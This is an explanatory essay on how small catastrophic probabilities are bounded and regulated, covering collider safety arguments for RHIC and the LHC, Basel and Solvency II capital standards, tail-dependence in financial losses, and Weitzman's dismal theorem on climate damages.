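
A new particle collider has no service record like an airliner's, because physicists build it to produce collisions that no laboratory has produced before. Before two such machines started up, physicists had to argue from theory and astronomy that the collisions would not destroy the Earth. One was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The other was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, which first ran in 2008 and mainly collides protons.

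### The evidence from cosmic rays

Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to examine the fears about RHIC. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considered three scenarios:

- A collision creates a tiny black hole, which swallows the matter around it.
- Empty space turns out not to be in its lowest-energy state, and a collision starts a bubble of the lower state. The bubble expands at the speed of light and destroys everything it reaches.
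- A collision creates a *strangelet*, a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If it were stable and negatively charged, it would attract nuclei and convert them until it had consumed the planet.

Black holes were easy to dismiss at RHIC because gravity in its collisions would reach at most 10⁻²² of the strength needed to form one. For the other two scenarios, the main evidence came from cosmic rays, which are fast nuclei from space that have struck one another and the bodies of the solar system for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. RHIC's planned ten years would add 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of destroying the vacuum below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. The bound for gold was weaker, at 2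 × 10⁻²⁶, because gold is much rarer in cosmic rays.

The Moon's survival is weaker evidence about strangelets. RHIC's beams collide head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. But a cosmic ray that hits the Moon sends the products onward at high speed, and a fast strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. The bound therefore depends on how fast strangelets would move and which natural collisions are comparable to RHIC's.

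| Collisions on the Moon that count | Bound on disaster over RHIC's life |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at that lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 (no bound) |

Jaffe and colleagues favoured the first row because theory suggests that lower energies produce strangelets more easily and that iron is nearly as suitable as gold. Every row is based on the assumption that some strangelets would emerge slowly enough to survive in the Moon.

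Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided that assumption by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into star-forming gas clouds, and the stars that contained them would eventually explode. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, so at most one collision in 10¹⁹ can produce a dangerous strangelet. The probability of producing one over RHIC's life is therefore at most 2 × 10⁻⁸. The bound fails if strangelets last, for example, one second, which is long enough to start growing at RHIC but far too short to reach a star. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further loopholes. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that no purely empirical bound was fully satisfactory and relied mainly on theory.

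In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. They gave no probability of disaster and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat".

Cosmic rays are evidence only about collisions that happen in nature. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, estimates that starting a bubble in the Higgs field would take about 1,000 overlapping Higgs bosons. Two colliding cosmic rays have a negligible chance of producing them, and many cosmic rays have never collided at once. If a far more powerful machine made many particles collide at once, the survival of the universe so far would not show that the machine was safe.

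### How many deaths a tiny bound allows

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) multiplied the probability bounds by the 6 billion people then alive. A bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the Moon bound of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000. Kent thought it clear that RHIC would never have been approved if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

The first version of the Brookhaven report said that bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the physicists removed such remarks and declined to say what bound would be acceptable. Dar and colleagues had called it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their bound allows an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

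All these figures are upper limits, and Kent accepted that the true risk is zero if current theory is right. Kent objected that physicists had presented the bounds as sufficient reassurance when nobody had argued for a threshold to judge them by. Kent derived one from British policy on radioactive waste, which requires operators to keep reducing a risk until it is below 1 in a million a year. If a radioactive waste accident would kill about five people, a disaster that kills 6 billion is roughly a billion times worse, and the same policy implies a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Counting the 10¹⁷ people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

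De Rújula, who led CERN's panel, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But the product is the expected loss, and risk-averse people would consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as that many certain deaths. A better objection is that Kent's limit ignores benefits. Kent partly agrees, since the chance that basic research leads to a discovery that saves many lives may well exceed 10⁻¹⁵. This weakens the case for such a strict limit, but it doesn't make 120 expected deaths negligible.

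### The chance that the argument is wrong

A limit of 10⁻¹⁵ is useful only if someone can show that a risk is that small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why this is so hard. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The catastrophe must happen either with A true or with A false, so

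P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report gives a catastrophe a probability of 10⁻⁹, and one in a thousand arguments of this kind is flawed. The first term is then 0.999 × 10⁻⁹, and the second depends on how likely the catastrophe is if the argument is flawed.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Second term | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 10,000 |
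| 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹² | 1 in a billion |

The second term is larger than the first unless the probability of catastrophe, if the argument fails, is below 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for this probability as an illustration, which makes the risk a thousand times the reported figure.

A sensitivity analysis of the report would miss this. Suppose an analyst varies the cosmic-ray rates and finds that P(X|A) could be a hundred times higher, at 10⁻⁷. With 1 in 1,000 for P(X|not A), the total rises only from 1.0 to 1.1 in a million. Even if better data reduced P(X|A) to zero, the total would still be 1 in a million. Neither P(not A) nor P(X|not A) is an input to the report's model, so varying the model's inputs doesn't test them, however wide the ranges. Completeness uncertainty in nuclear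 risk assessment is part of the same problem, but an argument can also fail because of a wrong theory or an arithmetic error.

Doubt about the argument behind a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because almost every other possible value is higher. If the reported risk were 50%, doubt could lower the estimate as easily as raise it.

The weakest point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that only one argument in 10,000 is flawed. For the collider to be acceptable, P(X|not A) must then be below 0.15%, and they think it is too bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

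Physicists reasonably reply that a flaw in the safety argument removes one reason to think a collider is safe but doesn't supply a reason to think it is dangerous. Jaffe and colleagues made much the same point about the loopholes in their bounds. A dangerous strangelet would still have to belong to a stable kind of matter, survive while small, carry a negative charge and form in a collision. If each condition had an independent 1% chance, P(X|not A) would be 10⁻⁸ and the second term only 10⁻¹¹. But the low chances come largely from the same theory of quarks. If the safety argument fails because that theory is wrong, the four chances may be neither low nor independent.

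### How often safety arguments fail

To estimate P(not A), Ord and colleagues looked at error rates elsewhere. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, and a statistical model suggested the rate would be 0.1% to 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Hospital staff got 1–2% of drug doses wrong.

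These retraction rates are only loosely relevant to colliders, because they come from medicine and most errors leave a paper's main conclusion intact. If every error counts as a flaw, P(not A) is large but P(X|not A) is small, because most errors don't hide a danger. The product of the two depends on how often an error hides a real disaster, which retraction rates don't measure.

It helps to ask separately whether the theory is adequate (T), whether the model built on it is adequate (M) and whether the calculation is correct (C):

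P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory, but their model left out reactions of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin wrongly estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because his theory was incomplete, as nobody yet knew of radioactive heating. Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. The argument for the supernova bound has about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

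The collider debate has produced its own errors. Five years after RHIC began running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that nobody can observe a universe in which they have already been destroyed. We would observe our own survival even if vacuum decay were common and we had been lucky, so our survival cannot by itself support a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

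Tegmark and Bostrom offered a replacement argument. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, and if something regularly sterilised regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They inferred that natural catastrophes of this kind strike a planet at most about once in a billion years. Assuming that accelerators are at least a thousand times less likely to cause one than nature is, they put the risk below 10⁻¹² a year.

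Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the date gives no information about disasters that can strike a planet only after it has formed. The objection has less force against the longer version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper, which relies on the date mainly for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that, on the Brookhaven group's most cautious assumptions, the factor of a thousand shrinks to ten, which would raise the bound to 10⁻¹⁰. The published version of Kent's own paper on risk thresholds mistakenly doubled the weakest Brookhaven bound, as Kent acknowledged in 2015. None of these errors made a collider dangerous, but they make 1 in 1,000 look like a modest estimate of how often safety arguments fail.

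### When a second argument helps

A second argument reduces the risk if it can still hold when the first one fails. Suppose two arguments each fail once in a thousand cases, and catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance if both fail. If the failures are independent, both arguments fail once in a million cases, and the second term falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. If one in ten of the flaws in the first argument also invalidates the second, the term is 10⁻⁷. Most of that risk comes from shared flaws, as with the reactor's two diesel generators. Kent warned that the theoretical and empirical cases for RHIC's safety overlap in this way, since the cosmic-ray bounds also rely on theory.

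The LHC review did better with black holes, which some theories with extra dimensions would allow the machine to make. Ellis and colleagues gave three reasons not to worry:

- The holes should evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that physicists widely accept but had not directly observed.
- If they were stable, most would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged holes that cosmic rays make, and both bodies are still here.
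- If they were stable and neutral, they would grow too slowly to matter in a space-time of seven or more dimensions. With five or six, cosmic rays would already have produced holes that destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

The first two reasons are linked in a way that strengthens the safety argument. A black hole would lose its charge through a process similar to Hawking radiation, so if Hawking radiation does not occur, the holes probably stay charged. But Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*, note that Hawking radiation depends on the hole's horizon in a way that the loss of charge does not. Holes could therefore lose their charge even if Hawking radiation does not occur, which would leave them stable and neutral. The third reason covers this case with evidence from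 stars.

That evidence has to be checked again for each more powerful machine. For a collider with seven times the LHC's energy, Sokolov and Pshirkov ruled out stable charged black holes. They also found that the earlier method of counting the neutral black holes trapped in the Earth would miss up to half of them at that energy, because it treated every hole as having the same mass.

### Risks too small to count

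If no argument is certain, nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They don't cancel out for a collider, because physicists have described ways it could cause a disaster.

Defenders of precautionary rules therefore usually add a *de minimis* threshold, below which a risk doesn't count. Some versions exclude scenarios that are too improbable, and others exclude those with too little scientific support. Strangelets are hard to classify under the second kind. Respected physicists proposed that strange matter might be stable, but nobody has found any, and most calculations give it a positive charge, which would make it harmless.

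People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a numerical threshold for acceptable risk, called the "asteroid test". An asteroid 10 km across hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If one in ten such impacts would wipe out humanity, the natural risk of extinction from them is 10⁻⁹ a year. Under the test, any artificial risk below that is acceptable. The supernova bound for RHIC, at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, narrowly fails. Kent objects that an unavoidable risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one, just as an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that many more die naturally.

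Small risks also add up. Suppose regulators ignore every risk of global catastrophe below 1 in a million a year, and there are 1,000 independent risks just under that line. Together, these risks amount to about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. Whether regulators ignore a risk also depends on how they divide it up. The supernova bound is 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC's whole ten-year run and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year, so regulators with a threshold of 10⁻⁸ would consider the risk if they assessed the whole run, but ignore it if they assessed each year separately.

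The obvious remedy is to limit the total risk and divide it among its sources, as aviation regulators did with failure conditions. But the regulators had to guess how many failure conditions there were, and a list of everything that might end the world would be much less complete. Each source's share would also be extremely small. If one safety argument in a thousand is flawed, meeting Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year requires P(X|not A) to be below 10⁻¹², which no existing method could demonstrate.

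Kent accepts that a policy nobody can apply consistently would need rethinking, but wants to see specific cases before giving up strict limits. Kent thought more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds on RHIC's risk very significantly before the full programme began.

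## Bank and insurance capital: guarding against the 1-in-1,000 year

Supervisors accept occasional failures of banks and insurers, whereas a collider must not destroy the Earth even once. The main protection for depositors and policyholders is *capital*, the money that a firm's owners have put in and stand to lose first. A bank that has lent out €100 and owes its depositors €92 has €8 of capital, so it can lose €8 before it owes more than it owns. Covering the loss of every loan would take €100 of capital, and the bank could then lend only its owners' money. Supervisors therefore decide how often losses may exceed capital.

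### One year in 1,000, one year in 200

The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors from the main financial centres, writes standards that national regulators turn into law. Its second set, Basel II, let large banks calculate their required capital from their own estimates of risk. *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (Basel Committee, 2005) explains that banks lose something on their loans every year and cover the average loss through interest and provisions. Capital is for the years that are worse than average, and losses should exceed it only once in a thousand years.

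This rule uses *value-at-risk*, which at a confidence level α is the loss that a firm exceeds with probability 1 − α. The one-year 99.9% value-at-risk is thus the financial counterpart of a 1,000-year flood level.

The Basel Committee said it chose a level as high as 99.9% because some of what then counted as capital was poor at absorbing losses, and because the banks' estimates and the model itself were bound to contain errors. The figure is therefore partly a safety margin, and a bank that met it exactly could be expected to fail more often than once in a thousand years. The 99.9% level also did not determine how much capital banks held overall, because the Committee planned to multiply the results by a scaling factor, which it estimated at 1.06, to keep total capital roughly where it had been under the old rules.

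The European law Solvency II holds insurers to a lower standard of 99.5% over one year, or one failure in 200 years. The European Commission introduced the figure as a working hypothesis in 2005, ran trial calculations with insurers and kept it. It corresponded roughly to a BBB credit rating. A stricter standard would have protected policyholders better but made European insurers less competitive abroad. Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, objects that Europe was emerging from the Napoleonic Wars 200 years ago, and that storms, buildings, courts and medicine have changed since. A 1-in-200 probability for next year doesn't require the past two centuries to have been alike, but Frezal is right that there is no record to estimate it from.

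### Beyond the quantile

Value-at-risk does not measure how large losses are once they exceed it. *Expected shortfall* is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases. After the crisis of 2007–2008, the Basel Committee replaced value-at-risk at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its rules for market risk, the risk of losses on traded assets.

If losses are normally distributed, changing from value-at-risk at 99% to expected shortfall at 97.5% makes almost no difference, because the two measures are 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. If losses follow a fat-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with three degrees of freedom, the figures are 2.62 and 2.91, so the new measure requires 11% more capital.

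Expected shortfall has a weakness too. It averages the losses on which a bank has least data, and if the tail is fat enough, the average is infinite. When European officials compared it with value-at-risk for insurers, they thought expected shortfall was better in theory but harder to implement properly and more exposed to modelling error. They kept value-at-risk as the benchmark. *The Calibration Standards* explains that an insurer with its own model may use another measure or time period if it can show its supervisor that policyholders are equally well protected.

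### What the mean and standard deviation leave open

Suppose an analyst knows the mean μ and standard deviation σ of a firm's yearly losses exactly, but not the shape of their distribution. The worst shape for value-at-risk has only two possible losses. With probability 1 − α the firm loses μ + kσ, and otherwise it loses μ − σ/k. For the standard deviation to come out as σ, k must satisfy

k = √(α/(1 − α)).

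By Cantelli's inequality, no distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can have a higher value-at-risk. At 99.9%, k is √999, or 31.6. The table compares this bound with three stronger assumptions. Its last column shows how often losses would exceed capital if the firm held 3.09σ above the mean, the right amount for a normal distribution.

| Assumed shape | 99.5% level | 99.9% level | Failures with 3.09σ |
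|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.58σ | 3.09σ | 1 in 1,000 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 3.37σ | 5.90σ | 1 in 157 |
| Worst case with a single peak | 9.4σ | 21.1σ | 1 in 24 |
| Worst case of any shape | 14.1σ | 31.6σ | 1 in 11 |

No real firm has only two possible losses, and nobody proposes capital of 31.6σ. The Student's t row is much more plausible, since daily share prices have tails about that fat. Switching from a normal distribution to Student's t raises the amount needed above the mean by 91% at the 99.9% level and by 31% at 99.5%, so the stricter the standard, the more this amount depends on the assumed tail. *Reinsurance as a Mechanism for Optimizing Capital Requirements* (2026) likewise describes the capital that Solvency II requires as extremely sensitive to the right tail of the losses.

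### When losses come together

Even perfect knowledge of each part of a firm's business would not be enough to determine its total risk, because losses in different parts may coincide. For two lines of business whose yearly losses each have a standard deviation of 1, the table gives the 99.9% value-at-risk of their combined losses, measured above the mean.

| Dependence between the two | Both normal | Both Student's t |
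|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.37 | 7.68 |
| Rise and fall together exactly | 6.18 | 11.79 |
| Worst possible | 6.58 | 14.92 |

The worst case pairs an extreme loss in one line with a less severe one in the other, so that the total passes a higher level in every one of the worst years. Perfect correlation requires less capital because it puts the most extreme losses of both lines in the same few years, far beyond the quantile, where value-at-risk ignores their size. Two firms with the same record in each line could need capital of 7.68 and 14.92.

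Heath, Campbell and colleagues (2009), a working party of British actuaries, warned against looking only at the return periods of single extreme events, because some events affect many parts of an insurer, or the whole market, at once. Dependence between losses also makes it harder to divide capital within a firm. In *On the Expected Maximum Deficit and the Optimal Allocation of Reserves*, Lefèvre and Zuyderhoff (2026) used Danish records of large fires to split a fixed reserve between buildings, contents and lost profits. One of their two methods looks at each type of loss separately, and the other also uses the way the losses coincide in the same fires. Because the results are sensitive to the assumed dependence, Lefèvre and Zuyderhoff advise against treating them as a prescription.

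In Basel II, a single number handles dependence. For a one-year loan, the capital per euro lent is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999))/√(1 − R)) − PD],

where PD is the borrower's average yearly probability of default, LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses on default, N is the cumulative normal distribution and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' fortunes follow the economy. The term in N is the share of such loans that defaults in the 1-in-1,000 year.

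For a large company with a PD of 1%, the Committee's formula sets R at 19%, and the share that defaults in that year is 14%. If the bank loses 45% of each loan that defaults, it needs 0.45 × (0.140 − 0.01), or about 5.9 cents of capital per euro. Varying R alone gives:

| True correlation R | Defaults in the 1-in-1,000 year | Years in which losses exceed capital set for R = 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 9% | 1 in 13,000 |
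| 19% | 14% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30% | 22% | 1 in 214 |
| 40% | 32% | 1 in 108 |

For administrative reasons, supervisors wanted the capital for a loan to depend only on that loan, not on the bank's other lending. Essentially the only models that allow this assume one common factor and a very large number of small loans, so the Committee adopted that structure and assumed that the factor is normally distributed. It estimated R for companies from supervisors' default records, but for household loans it also worked backward from the capital that large banks calculated for themselves. If a bank is less diversified than the formula assumes, its supervisor decides how to respond.

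### Optimising against the worst distribution

If the distribution is unknown, a firm can choose the decision that does best against the worst distribution in a stated set. This is *distributionally robust optimisation*. With a decision x, an uncertain quantity Y, a cost f and a set of distributions 𝒬, the problem is

minimise over x the largest value of E_Q[f(x, Y)] over all Q in 𝒬.

This method applies the minimax rule to a set of probability distributions instead of states of the world. The set might contain every distribution with a given mean and standard deviation, as in the bound above, or every distribution within some distance of the one estimated from the data. The method guards against the worst distribution in the set, so how cautious it is depends on which distributions the set includes.

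Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) show this in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* with a shop that orders stock before it knows demand. Each item costs 2 and sells for 10, unsold items are worthless, and each unmet order costs a further 4. Demand averages 10 in 90% of cases and 100 in the rest. Ordering 24 items gives the lowest average cost on 100 simulated demands.

Gotoh and colleagues then solved the problem with two sets. One limits the chi-squared distance from the data, a measure of how much the probabilities change overall. For small changes, the worst-case cost in this set rises in proportion to the standard deviation of the cost, so a robust shop tries to reduce that spread and orders 44. The other, called "budgeted", limits how much more likely any single outcome can become. The worst distribution then makes nearly every outcome slightly more likely and takes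 the probability away from the lowest-cost ones. The penalty is the gap between the average cost and the lowest cost, so a robust shop tries to shorten the low-cost tail and orders 18.

The shop's costs are highest on days of very high demand. If customers want 300 items, the cost is 912 with the ordinary order of 24, 672 with an order of 44, and 984 with the budgeted solution's order of 18. The budgeted solution shortens the low-cost tail of the distribution and lengthens the high-cost tail, so the "robust" order is more vulnerable to errors in the probability of high demand than the order that ignores uncertainty.

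The two sets do not always conflict. Gotoh and colleagues minimised the expected shortfall of a portfolio of 30 industry stock indices, using 1,082 months of returns. The budgeted set also reduced sensitivity to the very largest losses, though less efficiently than a set aimed at them. They recommend first looking at the cost distribution of the ordinary solution, then choosing a set that targets its long tail. This is sensible advice, but it works only if the long tail appears in the data.

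Insurers often have several catastrophe models rather than a single loss distribution. In *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints*, Bernard, Blier-Wong and Lauzier (2026) applied three models to a hypothetical insurance programme in which an insurance pool, two reinsurers, a catastrophe bond and a government backstop share the losses. A yearly loss of 130 billion is a 1-in-240-year event in the main commercial model, 1 in 520 in a second commercial model and 1 in 110 in a model adjusted for climate change. Bernard and colleagues looked for the agreement with the lowest worst-case total cost of risk across the three models.

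The model that gives the worst result depends on the size of the backstop. Up to about 17 billion of public cover, it is the climate model, which assigns a higher probability to the largest losses than the other two do. Above 21.5 billion, it is the second commercial model, which has the thinnest tail of the three but the highest average loss. Once the government covers more of the extreme losses, the frequent medium-sized ones matter more.

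The switch changes the value of public cover. The first billion lowers the total cost of risk by 0.027 billion under the main model alone, and by 0.050 billion when the agreement has to withstand all three models. At 21.5 billion of cover, an extra billion saves 0.019 billion under the main model but only 0.006 billion when the agreement has to withstand all three. Guarding against more models can therefore be a reason for the government to insure less.

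Bernard and colleagues point out that their set does not include mixtures of the three models, which could give a worse result than any one of them, and that the results depend on how the calculation treats losses above 250 billion. All three models also assume that the sizes of catastrophes follow a lognormal distribution and that catastrophes arrive independently, so an agreement that is robust over the set has not been tested against hurricanes that come in clusters.

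### The losses of 2007–2008

In 2007 the Swiss bank UBS lost more than its one-day 99% value-at-risk on 29 days. A year of about 250 trading days should produce two or three such losses. Models based on the calm years before the crisis had understated both the size of daily price movements and their tendency to come in runs.

Dependence did even more damage in mortgage securities. Banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold the rights to the repayments in slices, with the safest slice losing money only after all the others. Suppose 5% of the loans default on average and the top slice is safe until more than 30% do. In the single-factor model that Basel II uses, the chance of a loss on that slice is 1 in 5 million at a correlation of 5%, 1 in 230 at 20%, and 1 in 40 at 40%. American house prices had not fallen nationwide for decades, so the data seemed to support low correlations. Standard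 & Poor's had put the five-year default probability of top-rated securities assembled from such slices at 0.12%, but about 28% of them defaulted.

It is harder to judge the 99.9% rule from the crisis, because Basel II was only just coming into force in Europe and American banks were still under the older rules. The number of failed banks is also weak evidence because the failures, like the three reactor meltdowns at Fukushima, were not independent. In a model where one factor drives all losses, diversified banks fail in the same year. A 1-in-1,000 year has about a 2% chance of falling within any given 20 years, so one crisis alone cannot refute the 99.9% figure.

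Only a quarter to a half of the capital that Basel II required had to be of a kind that absorbs losses while the bank is still operating. Kiema and Jokivuolle (2013), in *99.9%*, estimate that for a bank with loans of average quality, this part was enough with a probability of 95–99%, which means a failure every 20 to 100 years. Their estimate doesn't depend on how one counts crises. Counting the bank's interest income as an extra buffer lowers the expected failure rate, but it remains substantial, and it is higher for banks with riskier loans. The Committee had raised the confidence level partly to make up for weak forms of capital, but on these estimates it didn't raise it nearly enough.

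### Moving risk past the quantile

A bank can rearrange its business once it knows how supervisors measure risk, whereas the sea does not respond to the height of a dike. Suppose a bank receives €2 million a year for insuring someone against an event with a yearly probability of 0.09%, and has to pay €1 billion if it happens. If this is the bank's only business, its 99.9% value-at-risk shows no loss, because the event is just rarer than 1 in 1,000. On average the bank earns €1.1 million a year, and its managers will probably retire before the event happens.

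Expected shortfall at 99.9% is €898 million for the same contract, so the risk now shows up. At 97.5%, the level in the market-risk rules, it is only €34 million because it averages the rare loss with many harmless years. The measure also depends on the bank's own estimate of the probability. A bank that claims 0.009% instead of 0.09% cuts its expected shortfall at 99.9% to €88 million, and no realistic record could prove the claim wrong.

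The insurer AIG had a business of this kind. It earned small yearly fees for guaranteeing top-rated debt, much of it for European banks that used the guarantees to reduce their capital requirements. In September 2008 AIG needed an $85 billion emergency loan from the Federal Reserve.

Firms can also lower their reported risk by choosing a favourable model. Grochola and Schluetter (2023) cite evidence that banks deliberately select and calibrate models to do this, and note that Solvency II gives insurers many more options than the Basel rules give banks. Modelling is expensive, so in practice only large banks can benefit from it. When Basel II was still a proposal, Kupiec (2001) warned in *The New Basel Capital Accord* that the proposed calibration could concentrate credit risk in the institutions least able to measure and manage it.

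### Leverage limits and other floors

A *leverage limit* requires a bank to have capital equal to at least a fixed share of everything it owns, whatever the estimated risk. The Basel Committee introduced an international minimum of 3% after the crisis. A leverage limit has the advantage of using no probabilities, so it requires no assumption about the tail.

The difference is largest for loans that look very safe. If a bank puts a company's yearly default probability at 0.03% and expects to lose 45% of the loan on default, the Basel formula requires 0.61 cents of capital per euro on a one-year loan. Each euro of capital could then support €165 of lending. If the true probability is 1%, the loan needs 5.9 cents, nearly ten times as much. The leverage limit requires 3 cents in either case, which is five times what the formula requires at 0.03% but too little if the true probability is 1%.

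Northern Rock shows why supervisors wanted a leverage limit. In June 2007 the British regulator approved the mortgage lender's own risk models, which reduced the capital it needed, and in July the bank announced a higher dividend. Its assets were by then more than 50 times its common equity. In September depositors queued to withdraw their savings. The bank had run out of short-term funding but had not suffered large loan losses, so a leverage limit might not have saved it. The limit would still have restrained the rapid growth that the funding paid for.

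The main objection to a rule that ignores risk is that it encourages risk-taking. If government bonds and risky loans need the same 3 cents, a bank short of capital will prefer the loans, which pay more. European insurers had simpler rules before Solvency II, and *Review of Solvency II* notes that these were not sensitive to risk and did not explicitly cover market, credit or operational risk. An insurer could move money from bonds into shares without needing more capital for the extra risk.

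Supervisors now mostly use both kinds of rule and make each bank meet whichever requires more capital, so a bank gains less by gaming one of them. They also limit how far models can reduce the requirement. In its draft of Basel II, the Basel Committee (2003) proposed that model-based capital should not fall below 90% of the old requirement in the first year and 80% in the second. The current version is a permanent "output floor" at 72.5% of what a bank would need under the standard formulas. This floor protects against a model that understates risk only to the extent that the standard formulas are sound.

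As of 2026, the Basel Committee still lists its 2005 note on the 99.9% formula as current, and European insurers still calculate capital at 99.5%. The newer safeguards are only partly in place. The European Union's output floor is 55% in 2026 and will reach 72.5% in 2030. EU and British banks don't have to base their market-risk capital on expected shortfall before 2027.

American regulators, by contrast, reduced the additional leverage requirement for the largest banks from April 2026, because it had become the tightest limit on low-risk business such as dealing in government bonds. That argument is reasonable for government bonds, but it would have sounded just as reasonable in 2006 for the top slices of mortgage securities, which banks and rating agencies also considered low-risk.

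## Climate change: when the expected loss depends on the tail assumption

Bank supervisors require enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand, and leave the rest to governments. No outside body could rescue the world from a climate disaster, so climate economists usually try to average over every outcome. They use *integrated assessment models*, which join a simple climate model to a model of the world economy. William Nordhaus built the first one, DICE, in 1992. These models produce a *social cost of carbon*, the present value of the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide. In standard theory, any emission cut that costs less than this per ton is worth making. *A Guide to Macroeconomics and Climate Change* (Bilal and Stock, 2025) cites a survey of recent estimates, which range from $100 to $240 a ton, and some newer estimates above $1,000.

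Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss from climate change may be infinite or may depend almost entirely on outcomes that nobody has observed. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

### The dismal theorem

Let C be consumption per person about two centuries from now, after climate damage, with today's consumption set at 1. In Weitzman's model, an extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, people who have half as much value an extra unit four times as highly. The theorem concerns how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one more unit in the future:

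price = β E[C^(−η)] = β E[e^(−ηY)], where Y = ln C and β is a discount factor.

If Y follows a normal distribution with a known mean μ and standard deviation s, the price is finite and equals β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), a formula economists routinely use.

Weitzman changed only the assumption that people know s. In his model, they infer it from n observations and a prior proportional to s^(−k). Averaging over the values of s that remain possible turns the normal distribution into Student's t with n + k degrees of freedom. More data brings the t closer to the normal but never removes its fat tail. With ten degrees of freedom, the probability of an outcome at least five units of scale below the centre is 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million under the normal distribution. The ratio between the two probabilities grows further into the tail.

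As Y falls, its probability declines only as a power of the distance from the centre, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially. The exponential always wins in the end, so the price is infinite for any finite n. To get a finite answer, Weitzman put a floor D under consumption. The theorem states that, whatever n and k are, the price grows without limit as D approaches zero. It assumes the following:

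- Relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption approaches zero. The version with a floor also needs η above 1.
- The scale s is unknown, the prior for s has a power-law shape, and the number of observations is finite.
- For a given s, the observations are independent draws from one distribution, which may itself have a thin tail or even a hard limit.
- Nobody knows a positive level below which consumption cannot fall.

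A prior that falls faster than any power of s would make the price finite. Weitzman replied that the answer would then depend on that prior, which cannot be determined from the data.

### A floor nobody can observe

A smaller model shows the same problem. Let consumption be e^(−Z), where Z follows an exponential distribution with rate a, and let disutility be 1/C, or e^Z. This corresponds to η = 2. The average disutility is

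E = ∫₀^∞ e^z · a e^(−az) dz = a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

Now put a floor under consumption at a fraction 1/B of normal and count every worse outcome as if it were at the floor. For any a other than 1, the average becomes

E = (B^(1−a) − a)/(1 − a).

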